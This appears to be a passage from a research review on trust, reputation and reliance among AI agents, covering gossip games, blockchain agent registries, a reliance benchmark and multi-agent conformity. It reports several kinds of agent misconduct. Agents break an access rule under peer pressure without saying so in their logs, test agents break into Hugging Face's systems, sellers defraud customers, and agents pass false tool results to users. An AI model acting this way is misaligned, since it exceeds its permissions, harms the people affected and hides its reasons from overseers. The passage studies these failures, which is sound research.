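These results are for a game with no fixed end, where a good reputation can keep bringing rewards. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version with a known last round. Nobody has a selfish reason to help in that round, so reputation has no value in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help in this version, even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping. The reasoning models also helped more when the prompt gave future rewards more weight. An instruction to be nice would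 not produce this pattern, but the models were told to pursue long-term gain, which gave them a reason to maintain a good reputation.

Donors also became less willing to help an agent that always refused, as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two agents always refused, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the honest agents compared the gossip with their own experience and so still earned more than the liars.

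When the researchers replaced the messages with an unexplained rating of 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply. Explaining the ratings helped, but several models still cooperated less than they had with full messages. A written message can include the reason a donor refused, such as that the recipient was a cheat, which image scoring leaves out.

Gossip does not always affect agents as it affects people. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) compared simulated agents with human players in a gossip game, with and without the power to exclude someone from the group. People's average score rose from 29.8 to 42.9 when exclusion was possible. In five versions of the agents, the change ranged from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 5.4. Threatening an agent with exclusion may therefore have less effect than the human results suggest.

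In the experiments by Vallinder and Hughes, Ren and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues, reputation mostly reflected willingness to help, since a donor needs no skill to hand over units. A coding agent choosing a partner also needs to know whether the partner can write a correct patch, and these games provide almost no evidence about whether gossip conveys that kind of skill.

### Reputation among buyers and sellers

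Reputation is harder to rely on when buyers cannot tell whether they received what they needed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated such a market, in which expert sellers know more than their customers, as a mechanic does about a faulty car. Sellers not instructed to care about others tried to defraud customers, and repeated dealings did not make these sellers honest. Reputation had mixed effects on honesty. Prompting sellers to value fairness or the total benefit to both sides nearly eliminated dishonesty, although sellers prompted to value fairness often sold customers more service than they needed.

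Buyers contributed to the problem by choosing low prices without considering what sellers stood to gain from cheating. Reputation can deter sellers from cheating only if buyers avoid those with bad reputations. In this market, changing the sellers' instructions improved their honesty more than giving them reputations did.

Some designers combine reputation with direct instructions. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), the software adds a note to a merchant agent's prompt when its reputation falls. The note attributes the fall to the merchant's latest change to its product listing and includes the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." This may be a sensible way to run a marketplace, but a merchant that obeys may not have worked out for itself that its reputation matters. The software would also instruct a merchant to remove an honest disclosure if the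 disclosure had lowered its score.

### A suspicion that became a label

*Trick, Treat, or Trust?* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a simulation that illustrates how a written reputation can become hard to change. The simulation had 16 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a Halloween village. Eight house owners had most of the sweets, and eight monsters needed sweets to keep up their energy. Agents could post public signs that anyone could read or rewrite.

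One house owner, Reverend Silas Crane, kept a public log of visitors. In it he described Amenhotep, a mummy, as suspicious and likely to use flattery, and later as a confirmed deceiver. When Amenhotep dropped his grand manner and began to speak plainly, Silas took the change as further evidence of manipulation. This was unfair, and it was also a mistake in reasoning. If plain speech makes deceit more likely, continued flattery must make it less likely, so an observer who counts both against Amenhotep is no longer learning from his behaviour.

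Amenhotep then posted an account of the sweets he had received, and Silas publicly withdrew the accusation. At another house, Ebenezer Grubb kept the mummy on a list of refused visitors, even though Grubb's memory recorded giving him a sweet. Another resident, Hecuba, rewrote her unfavourable entry in Silas's log, and Silas changed it back.

Cognizant ran the simulation once, with one model, and gave every agent a personality. Silas's suspicion may have come from his character description, and Grubb may have had his own reasons for refusing the mummy. The story cannot show how often agents behave this way, but it does suggest precautions for a shared log, such as recording the evidence behind each label, keeping earlier versions, and sending corrections to everyone who read the original.

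### Registries for agents on public ledgers

Developers have begun to build reputation into the systems that agents use to find and pay one another. The largest public example is ERC-8004, a protocol for blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied its records on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May. By then the protocol had 173,473 registered agents and more than 150,000 pieces of feedback.

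The protocol has three registries, for identities, feedback and independent validation. The table shows what their records can establish, along with two additions that designers often propose.

| Record | What it attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An account controls this agent's entry | Whether the agent works |
| Signed feedback | An account posted this rating | Whether the reviewer ever used the agent |
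| Proof of payment | Money changed hands, if someone checks the proof | Whether the work was good |
| Validation | A validator approved or rejected a piece of work | Whether the validator is reliable |
| Forfeitable stake | Someone has money to lose if a dispute goes against them | Whether the agent is competent |

Only 3% of the agents registered on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. The protocol stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can still rate it from a new account. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of the feedback had no proof of payment and no link to a task.

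The ratings also lack a common scale. Under the label "review", some reviewers on Ethereum seem to have scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. Elsewhere, the same field holds response times or revenue in dollars. An agent that averages these numbers learns very little because it doesn't know what each one means. Zhu and colleagues' agents struggled with unexplained ones and zeros for much the same reason.

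Manipulating ratings costs almost nothing. On the Base blockchain, posting a rating typically cost $0.0027, and one maximum rating was enough to lift the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6% of reviewers there as probably coordinated, because their accounts traced back to a shared source of funds. Removing those reviewers' ratings would leave 86.8% of rated agents with none. The method may flag some honest reviewers, since an exchange or platform can fund accounts for many unrelated people. However, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there use, so most had probably never paid for the services they rated.

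The validation registry could provide stronger evidence. A validator might repeat an agent's work and forfeit a stake if its verdict proves wrong, or supply cryptographic proof that a computation ran correctly. But the researchers found no working version of this registry on any of the three blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves out validation because the registry held too little data.

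Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction and making it more expensive to influence a score as the money at stake grows. For example, reviewers could put down a deposit that they lose if a dispute against them succeeds. If a false review earns 5 and disputes expose one in ten false reviews, the deposit must be above 50 to make lying unprofitable. Somebody also has to judge the disputes, and an honest reviewer may stay silent if a wrong ruling could cost it 50.

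### Whether registry scores predict conduct

No field evidence appears to show that agents with higher registry scores do better work. Xiong and colleagues did not test this, and could not have done so from the ledgers alone, because agents do most of their work off the blockchain and it does not record the results. They also did not test whether manipulated scores led anyone to lose money. The sums were small, with a median of $0.70 in payments per agent on Base.

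Some agents are registered on more than one blockchain, and their reputation scores on one did not correlate significantly with their scores on another. If the scores measured reliability, the same agent should tend to score well on both. The comparison is imperfect, because reviewers on different blockchains rate different things and the protocol does not verify that two entries belong to the same agent.

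A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could record the scores, then order the same small jobs from agents with high, low and missing scores, without revealing that the jobs are a test. The researchers would need to be able to check the results, for example by ordering code and running it against hidden tests. The jobs would need to be identical because agents with good scores may attract harder work, which could make them look worse than they are. The test would also have to count agents that never reply, since a coding agent that chooses a partner from the registry needs one that works.

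## Testing whether agents rely on partners as the evidence warrants

A registry score that predicted good work would help an agent choose partners, but the agent could still rely on them too much or too little. Most of the experiments so far measured how much agents trust their partners and whether that trust changes with a partner's record. If the coding agent tests 30% of a partner's patches this month, down from 60% last month, it evidently trusts the partner more. Whether 30% is too few depends on how reliable the partner is, how much harm errors do and how much work the tests take. To test calibration, researchers work out how much reliance those facts justify and compare it with the agent's behaviour.

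### Matching trust to reliability

Researchers encountered this problem in people's use of machines long before language models existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins with examples of people relying on machines too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them.

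Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust can match ability on average and still be of little use, so they add two requirements. One is resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose one partner is right 60% of the time and another 95%. An agent that puts both at 77.5% has the right average but no resolution. With the values used earlier (L = 10, c = 1, s = 3), it would check both partners, although it should rely on the second. The other is specificity. An agent with specific trust judges a partner's documentation separately from its payment code, and this month's version of the partner separately from last month's.

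Trust can be high without being excessive. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people monitored an automated system of constant reliability. Participants who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

Lee and See also treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Castelfranchi and Falcone noted that an agent may likewise judge a partner correctly and still accept too much risk.

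### Why the rate of agreement is not enough

The simplest measure of reliance is how often someone follows an adviser. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use an example that exposes its weakness. An AI system answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets seven right. A person follows its advice on seven of the ten and gives the opposite answer on the other three. The person's final score can be anything from four to ten:

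| Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Following advice as often as it is right doesn't show that a person's reliance is well calibrated. In every row, the person follows 70% of the advice and 70% of the advice is right, but in the last row the person accepts every wrong answer. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad shouldn't even aim to match the two percentages, because following the adviser on a random 70% of questions gives an average score of 58%, while following it every time gives 70%.

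Agreement can also be a coincidence. If the coding agent and its partner find the same bug independently, neither has relied on the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for an answer before the advice and another one after it. They leave out the cases in which the first answer already matched the advice and calculate two rates from the rest:

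- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switched to the advice, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which people kept their first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong.

Too little reliance lowers the first rate and too much lowers the second. In one experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The rates were 29.6% and 71.9% for people who saw only the AI system's verdict, and 38.9% and 69.5% for people who also saw which words had influenced it. Only the rise in the first rate was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.05). These explanations may therefore have helped people recognise good advice, since making people more compliant would have lowered the second rate too.

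These rates depend on how a choice turned out, and a sensible choice can turn out badly. The AI system in this experiment was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. People's first answers were right about 55% of the time. At those odds, someone who could not tell good advice from bad should have kept every first answer, which would give a relative AI reliance of zero. Suppose instead that a coding agent is right 60% of the time, its partner is right 95% of the time, and the agent cannot tell which patches are bad. It should always defer to the partner, which would give a relative self-reliance of zero. The two rates would indicate extreme under-reliance in the first case and extreme over-reliance in the second, although both choices were the best available. To judge the decision itself, an experimenter needs to know the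 odds and stakes the trustor faced.

### How to calculate the best decision

Chu and Huang designed their benchmark, published in October 2026, so that they would know both. Each of its 324 scenarios is a small simulated job in which the prompt describes how the partners behave, what the model can do and what each action costs. The model makes three decisions in a row and sees whatever feedback its actions produce. The jobs fall into 23 categories, such as settling conflicting advice, responding to alarms and deciding when to take over a partner's work. In some scenarios the model can learn about a partner only by working with it. In others it can pay for an audit, help a partner improve, or test a partner that may soon be replaced.

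Because the rules are complete, Chu and Huang can calculate the expected cost of every action from that point to the end of the job:

total cost of an action = its expected cost now + the average lowest cost of the remaining stages

The average covers each kind of feedback the action might produce, weighted by its probability. The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards. It counts what the agent learns from an action as a benefit, because better information lowers the cost of later stages. This calculation produced the totals in the earlier three-job example.

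An action's regret (its extra cost over the best action) is hard to compare between scenarios, because some have much larger costs than others. The researchers therefore also calculate a normalised regret:

normalised regret = (cost of chosen action − cost of best action) / (cost of worst action − cost of best action)

If three actions would cost 8, 9 and 12 in total, choosing the second has a regret of 1 and a normalised regret of 0.25. The best action always scores 0 and the worst scores 1, so with only two actions, every mistake scores 1, even when the two costs are almost equal.

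### Results for seven models

The table gives the main results. The last two columns cover subsets of scenarios that the next two parts explain.

| Model | All three decisions best | Single decisions best | Normalised regret | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Paid more now to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 99.0% | 0.2% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 93.2% | 3.7% | 26 | 12 |
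| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 90.1% | 1.2% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 91.0% | 3.0% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 85.0% | 6.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 80.9% | 8.0% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 81.0% | 5.2% | 14 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so a language model can solve nearly all of the problems without a calculator or any other tool. The first column is a demanding measure because one mistake makes the whole scenario count as a failure. A model that gets 85% of its decisions right, with mistakes scattered at random, would get all three right in about 61% of scenarios, which is close to Sonnet's result.

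Some of the errors have nothing to do with trust. If a model's reply contained no readable action, Chu and Huang counted an error and ended the scenario. DeepSeek missed 82 later stages this way. Each unreadable reply can cut off at most two stages, so at least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors were unreadable replies. By the same reasoning, at least 49 of Qwen's 158 errors were too. DeepSeek's judgement of its partners was therefore better than its accuracy suggests. Its low normalised regret fits this, because the average would be much higher if unreadable replies were included as the worst choice.

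### Tests that cannot pay for themselves

The needless tests mentioned earlier came from the 74 scenarios where one of two contributors might be replaced. Sonnet bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the best choice was to buy none.

In one of those scenarios, an archive team can test a junior source for a fee of 0.30. The result would let the team make slightly better choices later, but this would lower its expected later costs by only 0.046, so buying the test raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Sol skipped the test and the other six models bought it. Gemini's test came back positive, and it made the best choice at every later stage, so looking only at the rest of the job would not reveal that buying the test was a mistake.

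Many of the needless tests were clearer mistakes than the one in this example, where the loss is only about 2.5% of the total. Of the 108 needless tests that the models bought between them, 61 had no value even before the fee, because no result could have improved a later decision. Sonnet bought a test in 15 of the 17 scenarios where neither available test had any value.

Sonnet bought the right test in 38 of the 42 scenarios (90%) where a test was worth buying, but it also bought a test in 91% of the 32 scenarios where none was. Its decision to test apparently had almost nothing to do with whether a test would help. An agent that always bought the better test would have made the best first choice in 42 of the 74 scenarios, and Sonnet did so in 41. DeepSeek was far more selective. It bought the right test in 36 of the 42 scenarios where one was worthwhile and a needless test in only 5 of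 the other 32.

These scenarios also show why the frequency of checking is a poor measure of calibration: needless checks can offset missing ones in the count. Haiku and GPT-6 Luna bought similar numbers of tests across the 74 scenarios (at least 51 and at least 49), but Luna made the best first choice in 55 scenarios and Haiku in only 41. Haiku bought more tests that were not worth their fee, and it also skipped eight tests that were worth it, while Luna skipped four.

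### Learning about a partner through ordinary work

An agent can also learn about a partner without buying a test, if it divides the work so that the results are informative. Chu and Huang illustrate this with a route-planning job in which two advisers each propose a route. The model can use one adviser's route or reserve both. Reserving both is slightly cheaper at first because the job succeeds if either route works:

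| First action | Expected cost now | Expected later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve both routes | 1.837 | 7.445 | 9.282 |
| Use one adviser's route | 1.860 | 6.821 | 8.681 |

If the model uses only one route, it learns whether the adviser who proposed it was right. If it reserves both and the job succeeds, it learns only that at least one adviser was right. Using one route is worse by 0.023 on the current job but better by 0.624 later, when the same advisers propose routes for other jobs. Sonnet and Haiku each reserved both routes.

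In 15 of the 50 scenarios built around repeated cooperation, the best first action also cost more at first. Sonnet chose the immediate saving in 14 of those 15 scenarios, Haiku in all of them, and Sol in none.

Sonnet behaved differently when the same kind of information came from an audit. Seven of these 15 cases have a matching scenario in the benchmark where ordinary work gives no early feedback and the model can pay 0.4 for an immediate check. Buying the check was the best choice in all seven scenarios, and Sonnet always bought it. In the seven ordinary versions, it always took the immediate saving.

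Chu and Huang conclude that learning through work and being willing to pay for checks are separate abilities. The comparison supports this, but Sonnet's results also fit a simpler explanation, that it takes extra protection whenever it is offered. A model that did this would buy the audits, buy the needless tests and reserve both routes. It would score perfectly on the audits without understanding what they were worth. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations with scenarios in which the more protective action is also the more informative one, but is still not worth its cost.

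The number of tests Sonnet bought makes it look more careful about checking its partners than it was. In ordinary work, it repeatedly gave up more useful information to save a small amount.

### Changing in the right direction but choosing badly

Chen's measure, like most measures of trust from behaviour, is based on whether an agent's behaviour changes after a partner succeeds or fails. Chu and Huang tested separately whether such a change leads to a good decision. They wrote 36 pairs of short histories, with the two histories in each pair differing only in the evidence about the partner or the rule that produced that evidence. The best action differed in 31 pairs and was the same in the other five.

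Sonnet changed or kept its choice as it should in all 36 pairs, but made the best choice in both histories in only 31. In one of the other five, a partner has done a first job under a default contract, and the model has to choose the terms for the next two jobs. The best choice is to keep the default contract if the first job passed a quality check, and to switch to a performance contract if it failed. The performance contract costs more but may encourage extra effort. Sonnet and Gemini both chose the performance contract after the pass and a guaranteed contract, which is even more protective, after the failure. All the models except Sol moved in the right direction on this pair but didn't make both of the best choices.

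A consistent bias is enough to produce this pattern. With the costs used earlier, an agent should rely on a partner that is right 90% of the time and check one that is right 60% of the time. If the agent underestimates every partner by 30 percentage points, it will treat the first as right 60% of the time and check it, and treat the second as right 30% of the time and do the work itself. The agent is rightly more cautious with the worse partner, but it makes the wrong choice with both. An experiment that tested only whether the agent responds to evidence would not detect these errors.

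Models can also consider the right facts about reliability but overlook how it affects the overall result. In an assembly job, one contributor handles timing and succeeds 69% of the time, and another handles compatibility and succeeds 55% of the time. The model can pay 0.6 to help one of them, which would raise the first to about 85% or the second to 77.5%. Sonnet chose to help the second, who would improve more. But the later stages depend more on timing, so helping the first gives a better expected total (12.4 compared with 14.3, where lower is better).

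Sonnet's choice to help the second contributor would have been right if the job simply needed both parts to work and they failed independently. The chance of success would then have been 53%, compared with 47% for helping the first. The choice was wrong because of the particular costs in this scenario. In eight of its nine first-stage mistakes in scenarios of this kind, Sonnet helped one contributor when it should have helped the other.

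### What happens when a model is given the probabilities

To rely on a partner sensibly, an agent must estimate how reliable the partner is and decide how to act on that estimate. Chu and Huang tried to separate these steps in 24 of the scenarios by adding the exact probability of each hidden state of the partners to the prompt. They then compared decisions that followed the same history with and without these probabilities.

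Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of eight and made five new ones. Sol, which had made no errors in these scenarios, made one. Qwen had the largest apparent gain, from 12 perfect scenarios to 20, but this seems to be mainly because more of its replies contained a usable action. Of the 39 decisions where both of its replies were readable, only two improved.

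The probabilities could correct only some errors because they cover only the first part of the calculation. In the three-job example, after a success on the first job, the added text gives a 0.5075 chance that the partner is in a good state for both kinds of work and a 0.2175 chance that it is in a good state for the first kind only. The model must add these to get 0.725, then combine that with the success rates for good and bad states to get a 0.735 chance of success. It must then convert this into an expected loss of 3.18 and compare the loss with the backup fee of 3.50. The added text can therefore help a model that had misestimated the 0.725, but not one that ignores later stages or overvalues protection.

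The reason for the new errors is less clear. The added probabilities may have drawn a model's attention away from costs. But some of the changes in both directions may have been chance. Language models often answer the same prompt differently, and Chu and Huang ran each version only once. Without a second run of the original prompt for comparison, nobody can say how many of the corrections or new errors the probabilities caused.

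Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) got more encouraging results from a similar idea in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. Their agents had to decide when to stop gathering information. For example, an agent could answer a factual question at once or search for supporting text first, with a penalty to its reward for searching. Agents given an estimate of how likely they were to be right balanced accuracy against such penalties better than agents without one. In a simpler game, where an agent could open boxes to look for a prize or guess where it was, even the small model Qwen3-8B could follow the recommended policy once it had the probabilities.

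The two results are compatible. Chu and Huang's prompts already contained everything needed to calculate the probabilities, so the added text saved the model some work but added no information. Ding and colleagues gave their agents information they lacked. In their question-answering task, the average gap between the models' stated confidence and their actual accuracy was about 62 percentage points. The researchers used past results to rescale the stated confidence, which reduced the gap to about 3 points, and then gave the agents the corrected figure. That figure was also more directly relevant to the decision, since it was the chance that an immediate answer would be right rather than the chance that a partner was in some hidden state.

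### How far the benchmark results apply

Chu and Huang wrote all 324 scenarios themselves, using 74 templates that by their own count contain only 31 different arrangements of outcomes and costs. In 47 scenarios, a list of actions fixed in advance does as well as any plan that responds to feedback, so those scenarios are a weak test of learning from a partner. The confidence intervals account for the choice of templates but not for the difference between these templates and real work. Even without allowing for that difference, the intervals for Sonnet, Haiku and Qwen overlap, so their order in the table is not reliable. A result like Sonnet's 14 out of 15 is unlikely to be due to chance, but each scenario was run only once, so the results don't measure how consistent a model is.

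The partners also have no aims of their own. Even in scenarios with contracts or strategic messages, the partner always acts according to the stated probabilities. It cannot start cutting corners when it notices that the model has stopped checking, as the late defectors did in Han and colleagues' simulations. Each job also ends after three decisions, which is too short for a long good record to make an agent careless.

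The most important limit is that the prompt gives the model the odds and the costs and tells it to minimise its total expected cost, which turns a question of trust into a probability problem. An agent that could write code might solve that problem exactly, so the low scores may understate what deployed agents could do with the same information. But no one tells a coding agent that its partner is right 90% of the time in one state and 30% in another, so the high scores may overstate how well deployed agents would do without being told.

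### When the agent must infer reliability for itself

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in that harder situation. The agents used a web search to answer questions, another language model to summarise documents, or a code executor to do arithmetic. The researchers altered the key part of each result without warning the agent. They measured how often the false content reached the agent's final answer, both overall and on questions that the same model usually got right without the tool.

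| Source | False content adopted, all cases | False content adopted where the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The second column counts how often wrong advice replaced a right answer, so it is close to the reverse of Schemmer and colleagues' relative self-reliance and has the same weakness. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right on its own and a code executor is normally right 99.9% of the time. When the two disagree, the executor is right about 99% of the time, so the model should usually accept its answer. Yang and colleagues made the tools wrong every time, which the agents had no reason to expect.

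That defence does not apply to the more obvious errors. When the researchers multiplied or divided the executor's numbers by more than two, the agents adopted the result 24.5% of the time. When they replaced the answer in search results with an unrelated one, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the agents adopted it 12.6% of the time, although no reasonable estimate of a search engine's reliability would justify doing so.

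The agents often seemed to notice that something was wrong. They tended to call the tools more often when the results were false, and in some of the available reasoning traces they questioned a result or even mentioned the right answer. They still gave the user the false one, rarely with any warning. As in the contract example, the models responded to the evidence but chose badly, and extra checking was again no sign of good judgement. When told to verify results, the agents adopted less false content from all three sources, with little loss of accuracy when the results were right. Labelling a search result as low-reliability also helped, though less.

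Claude Sonnet 5 took part in both experiments. In Chu and Huang's scenarios where a contributor might be replaced, it bought a test about nine times in ten, whether or not the test was worthwhile. In a smaller trial of Yang and colleagues' search task, Sonnet 5 and three other leading models adopted plausible false answers about half the time, and did so for 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. An agent that buys too many checks when they are listed as options may therefore still check too little when it has to think of checking on its own. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and a second search in Yang and colleagues' experiment would also have returned altered results.

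Sol's near-perfect score shows that it can act well on stated odds but not whether it can estimate them, since it did not take part in Yang and colleagues' experiment. An experimenter could test both skills in the same scenarios by giving a model either the partner's success rates, as Chu and Huang did, or a log of 20 past jobs from which to estimate them. The experimenter would calculate the best action for each version from the information it contained. If regret were much higher with the log, the model would be weak mainly at judging its partner, but if regret were about the same, it would be weak at deciding what to do.

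## Why groups of agents place trust badly

An agent that judges each partner well can still place too much trust in a group. Its members read one another's messages, often run on the same model and write to the same records, so several reports may rest on a single piece of evidence. If they also hold secrets or permissions for one another, one agent's mistake can expose the rest.

### When agreement is weak evidence

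Imagine that a partner tells the coding agent whether a patch is safe to merge, and a second agent gives the same answer. Each is right 80% of the time. If they work independently, both are right on 64% of patches and both are wrong on 4%, so an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If the second agent copies the first with probability k and otherwise works independently, the probability becomes:

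(0.64 + 0.16k) / (0.68 + 0.32k)

Copying half the time lowers it to 0.86. Copying every time lowers it to 0.80, which is what the first answer was worth alone.

With the values used earlier (L = 10, c = 1, s = 3), a second opinion is worthless if the second agent copies the first half the time. If the coding agent has only the first answer, it should check it, at an expected cost of 1.6. If it can also ask an independent second agent, it can check only when the two disagree, which lowers the expected cost to 1.2, so the second opinion is worth 0.4. If the second agent copies half the time, the expected cost is 1.6 again.

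Agents can make the same mistakes without communicating. Suppose that 15% of patches contain a kind of bug that both agents always miss, and that each agent is independently right on about 94% of the others. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but an answer they agree on is right only 83% of the time, so the coding agent should still check it.

When agents share a blind spot, adding more of them makes unanimous agreement less reliable. If ten such agents all agree, their answer is right about 76% of the time, less often than the answer of one agent alone. This is because at least one of the ten often dissents on an ordinary patch, but none dissents on the bug they all miss. A majority vote is more reliable, but it can't be right more than 85% of the time, however many agents vote.

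Language models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. A team that uses another company's model as a reviewer therefore gets a less independent check than it might expect.

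Goel and colleagues (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025) found that language models grading other models' answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A coding agent that chose its partners by such grades would tend to pick the ones whose bugs the grader misses.

Agents that answer in turn can reach a false consensus even if their evidence is independent. If the first two agents agree, the third should join them even when its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later agent is in the same position, so its answer reveals nothing about its own evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. If each agent alone would be right 80% of the time, ten agents that agree in this way are right about 94% of the time, the same as two. Ten such agents that agreed without seeing one another's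 answers would be wrong about once in a million cases.

### Following what teammates do

The agents in a cascade reason correctly from what they see, but agents may also follow their teammates without good reason. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, describes an experiment there. The experimenters told an agent in a finance team not to open a certain folder, but the report it had to finish required a file from that folder. It could obey by reporting that it was blocked. Before each step, it read a board of updates that the experimenters had written in the names of ten teammates.

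The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind about the rule, and in 98% when eight did. Arguments lowered the rate. In a separate series, it fell from 33% without interference to 11% when teammates insisted that someone had lifted the restriction. It also fell when they argued that breaking the rule would do less harm than leaving work blocked, and when one asked the agent to return a favour.

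The agent became more careful when teammates told it that the rule no longer applied. If it had sensibly read the eight reversals as evidence that nobody enforces the rule, it should have given those messages some weight too. It may have recognised open persuasion as something to resist but failed to recognise example as a form of persuasion. If so, it would be hard to guard against this kind of influence with a warning about manipulative messages. The result also differs from the persuasion experiments described earlier, in which friendly talk made models easier to argue out of an answer.

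The size of the effect is probably specific to this task. The experimenters adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, and an undecided agent is easier to sway. They also tested only one model. The more worrying result for an operator is that the agent never cited a teammate as a reason in over 400 violations, so reading its logs would not have revealed the influence.

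Agents sometimes cite their peers' behaviour as a reason for their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One message that OpenAI later published, which Laurmaa quotes, reads in part, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that the group made the individual agents' failures worse. It adds that the strength of the effect is unclear, because an agent was unlikely to find the others' message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Those that read it may therefore have been more willing to misbehave in the first place.

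One remedy for both copying and conformity is to collect each agent's answer before it sees anyone else's. But then the agents can't share what they know before voting. If only one reviewer knows that the payment service changed yesterday, the others will vote without that fact. The agents can discuss the question after this sealed vote and then vote again, which recovers most of the benefit of discussion. This takes a second round, however, and the operator has to decide which vote to believe when the two differ.

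### Labels and motives

A label on a message can change how much an agent trusts it. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that language models acting as judges trusted identical text more when it was labelled as written by a person. This fits the earlier finding that most models sent more money in the trust game to a partner labelled as human.

If the coding agent cannot tell whether a patch is right by reading it, and people's patches really are better, it should take into account the label saying who wrote the patch. But then anyone who can write the label can influence the agent's decision. A false label that raises the agent's estimate from 0.8 to 0.9 pushes it past the 0.857 threshold, so the agent stops checking. The operator can prevent this by removing labels that senders write themselves and letting only its own software identify the source. The agent then loses the information in the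 true labels, and it cannot tell apart partners with no established identity.

A sender's motives should also affect how much weight its recommendation gets. Suppose the coding agent thinks a library has an even chance of being reliable. A neutral reviewer recommends 90% of reliable libraries and 10% of unreliable ones, so its recommendation raises the estimate to 0.90. The seller's own agent recommends 95% of reliable libraries and 60% of unreliable ones, so its recommendation raises the estimate only to 0.61.

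*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Addison Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make this adjustment. In controlled experiments from cognitive science, the models discounted biased sources much as people do. With real sponsored adverts, their judgements followed the rational prediction much less closely, partly because other details in the adverts distracted them. Drawing the models' attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives brought their judgements considerably closer to that prediction.

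The models therefore seem to have the ability but not to use it reliably when a message contains a lot of other information, as messages between agents usually do. A reminder in the prompt takes only a sentence, but an agent looking for hidden motives will probably also trust some honest partners too little, and then check or redo work it could have used.

### How trust widens access

Misplaced trust can lead an agent to share too much, as well as to accept something it should have questioned. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2025) links trust to oversharing in experiments that pair an agent that holds sensitive information with one that needs help. In one scenario, a project manager's agent asks for the staffing budget. The total payroll is enough to answer, so a reply that adds names and individual salaries gives away too much.

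The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They recorded the over-exposure rate, which is the share of conversations in which the first agent disclosed more than the task required. They wrote 19 scenarios, set in a company, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony, and ran 1,488 conversations. The table gives the average rates for four models and three frameworks, the programs that pass messages between the agents.

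| Model | Framework | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% |
| DeepSeek | AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% |

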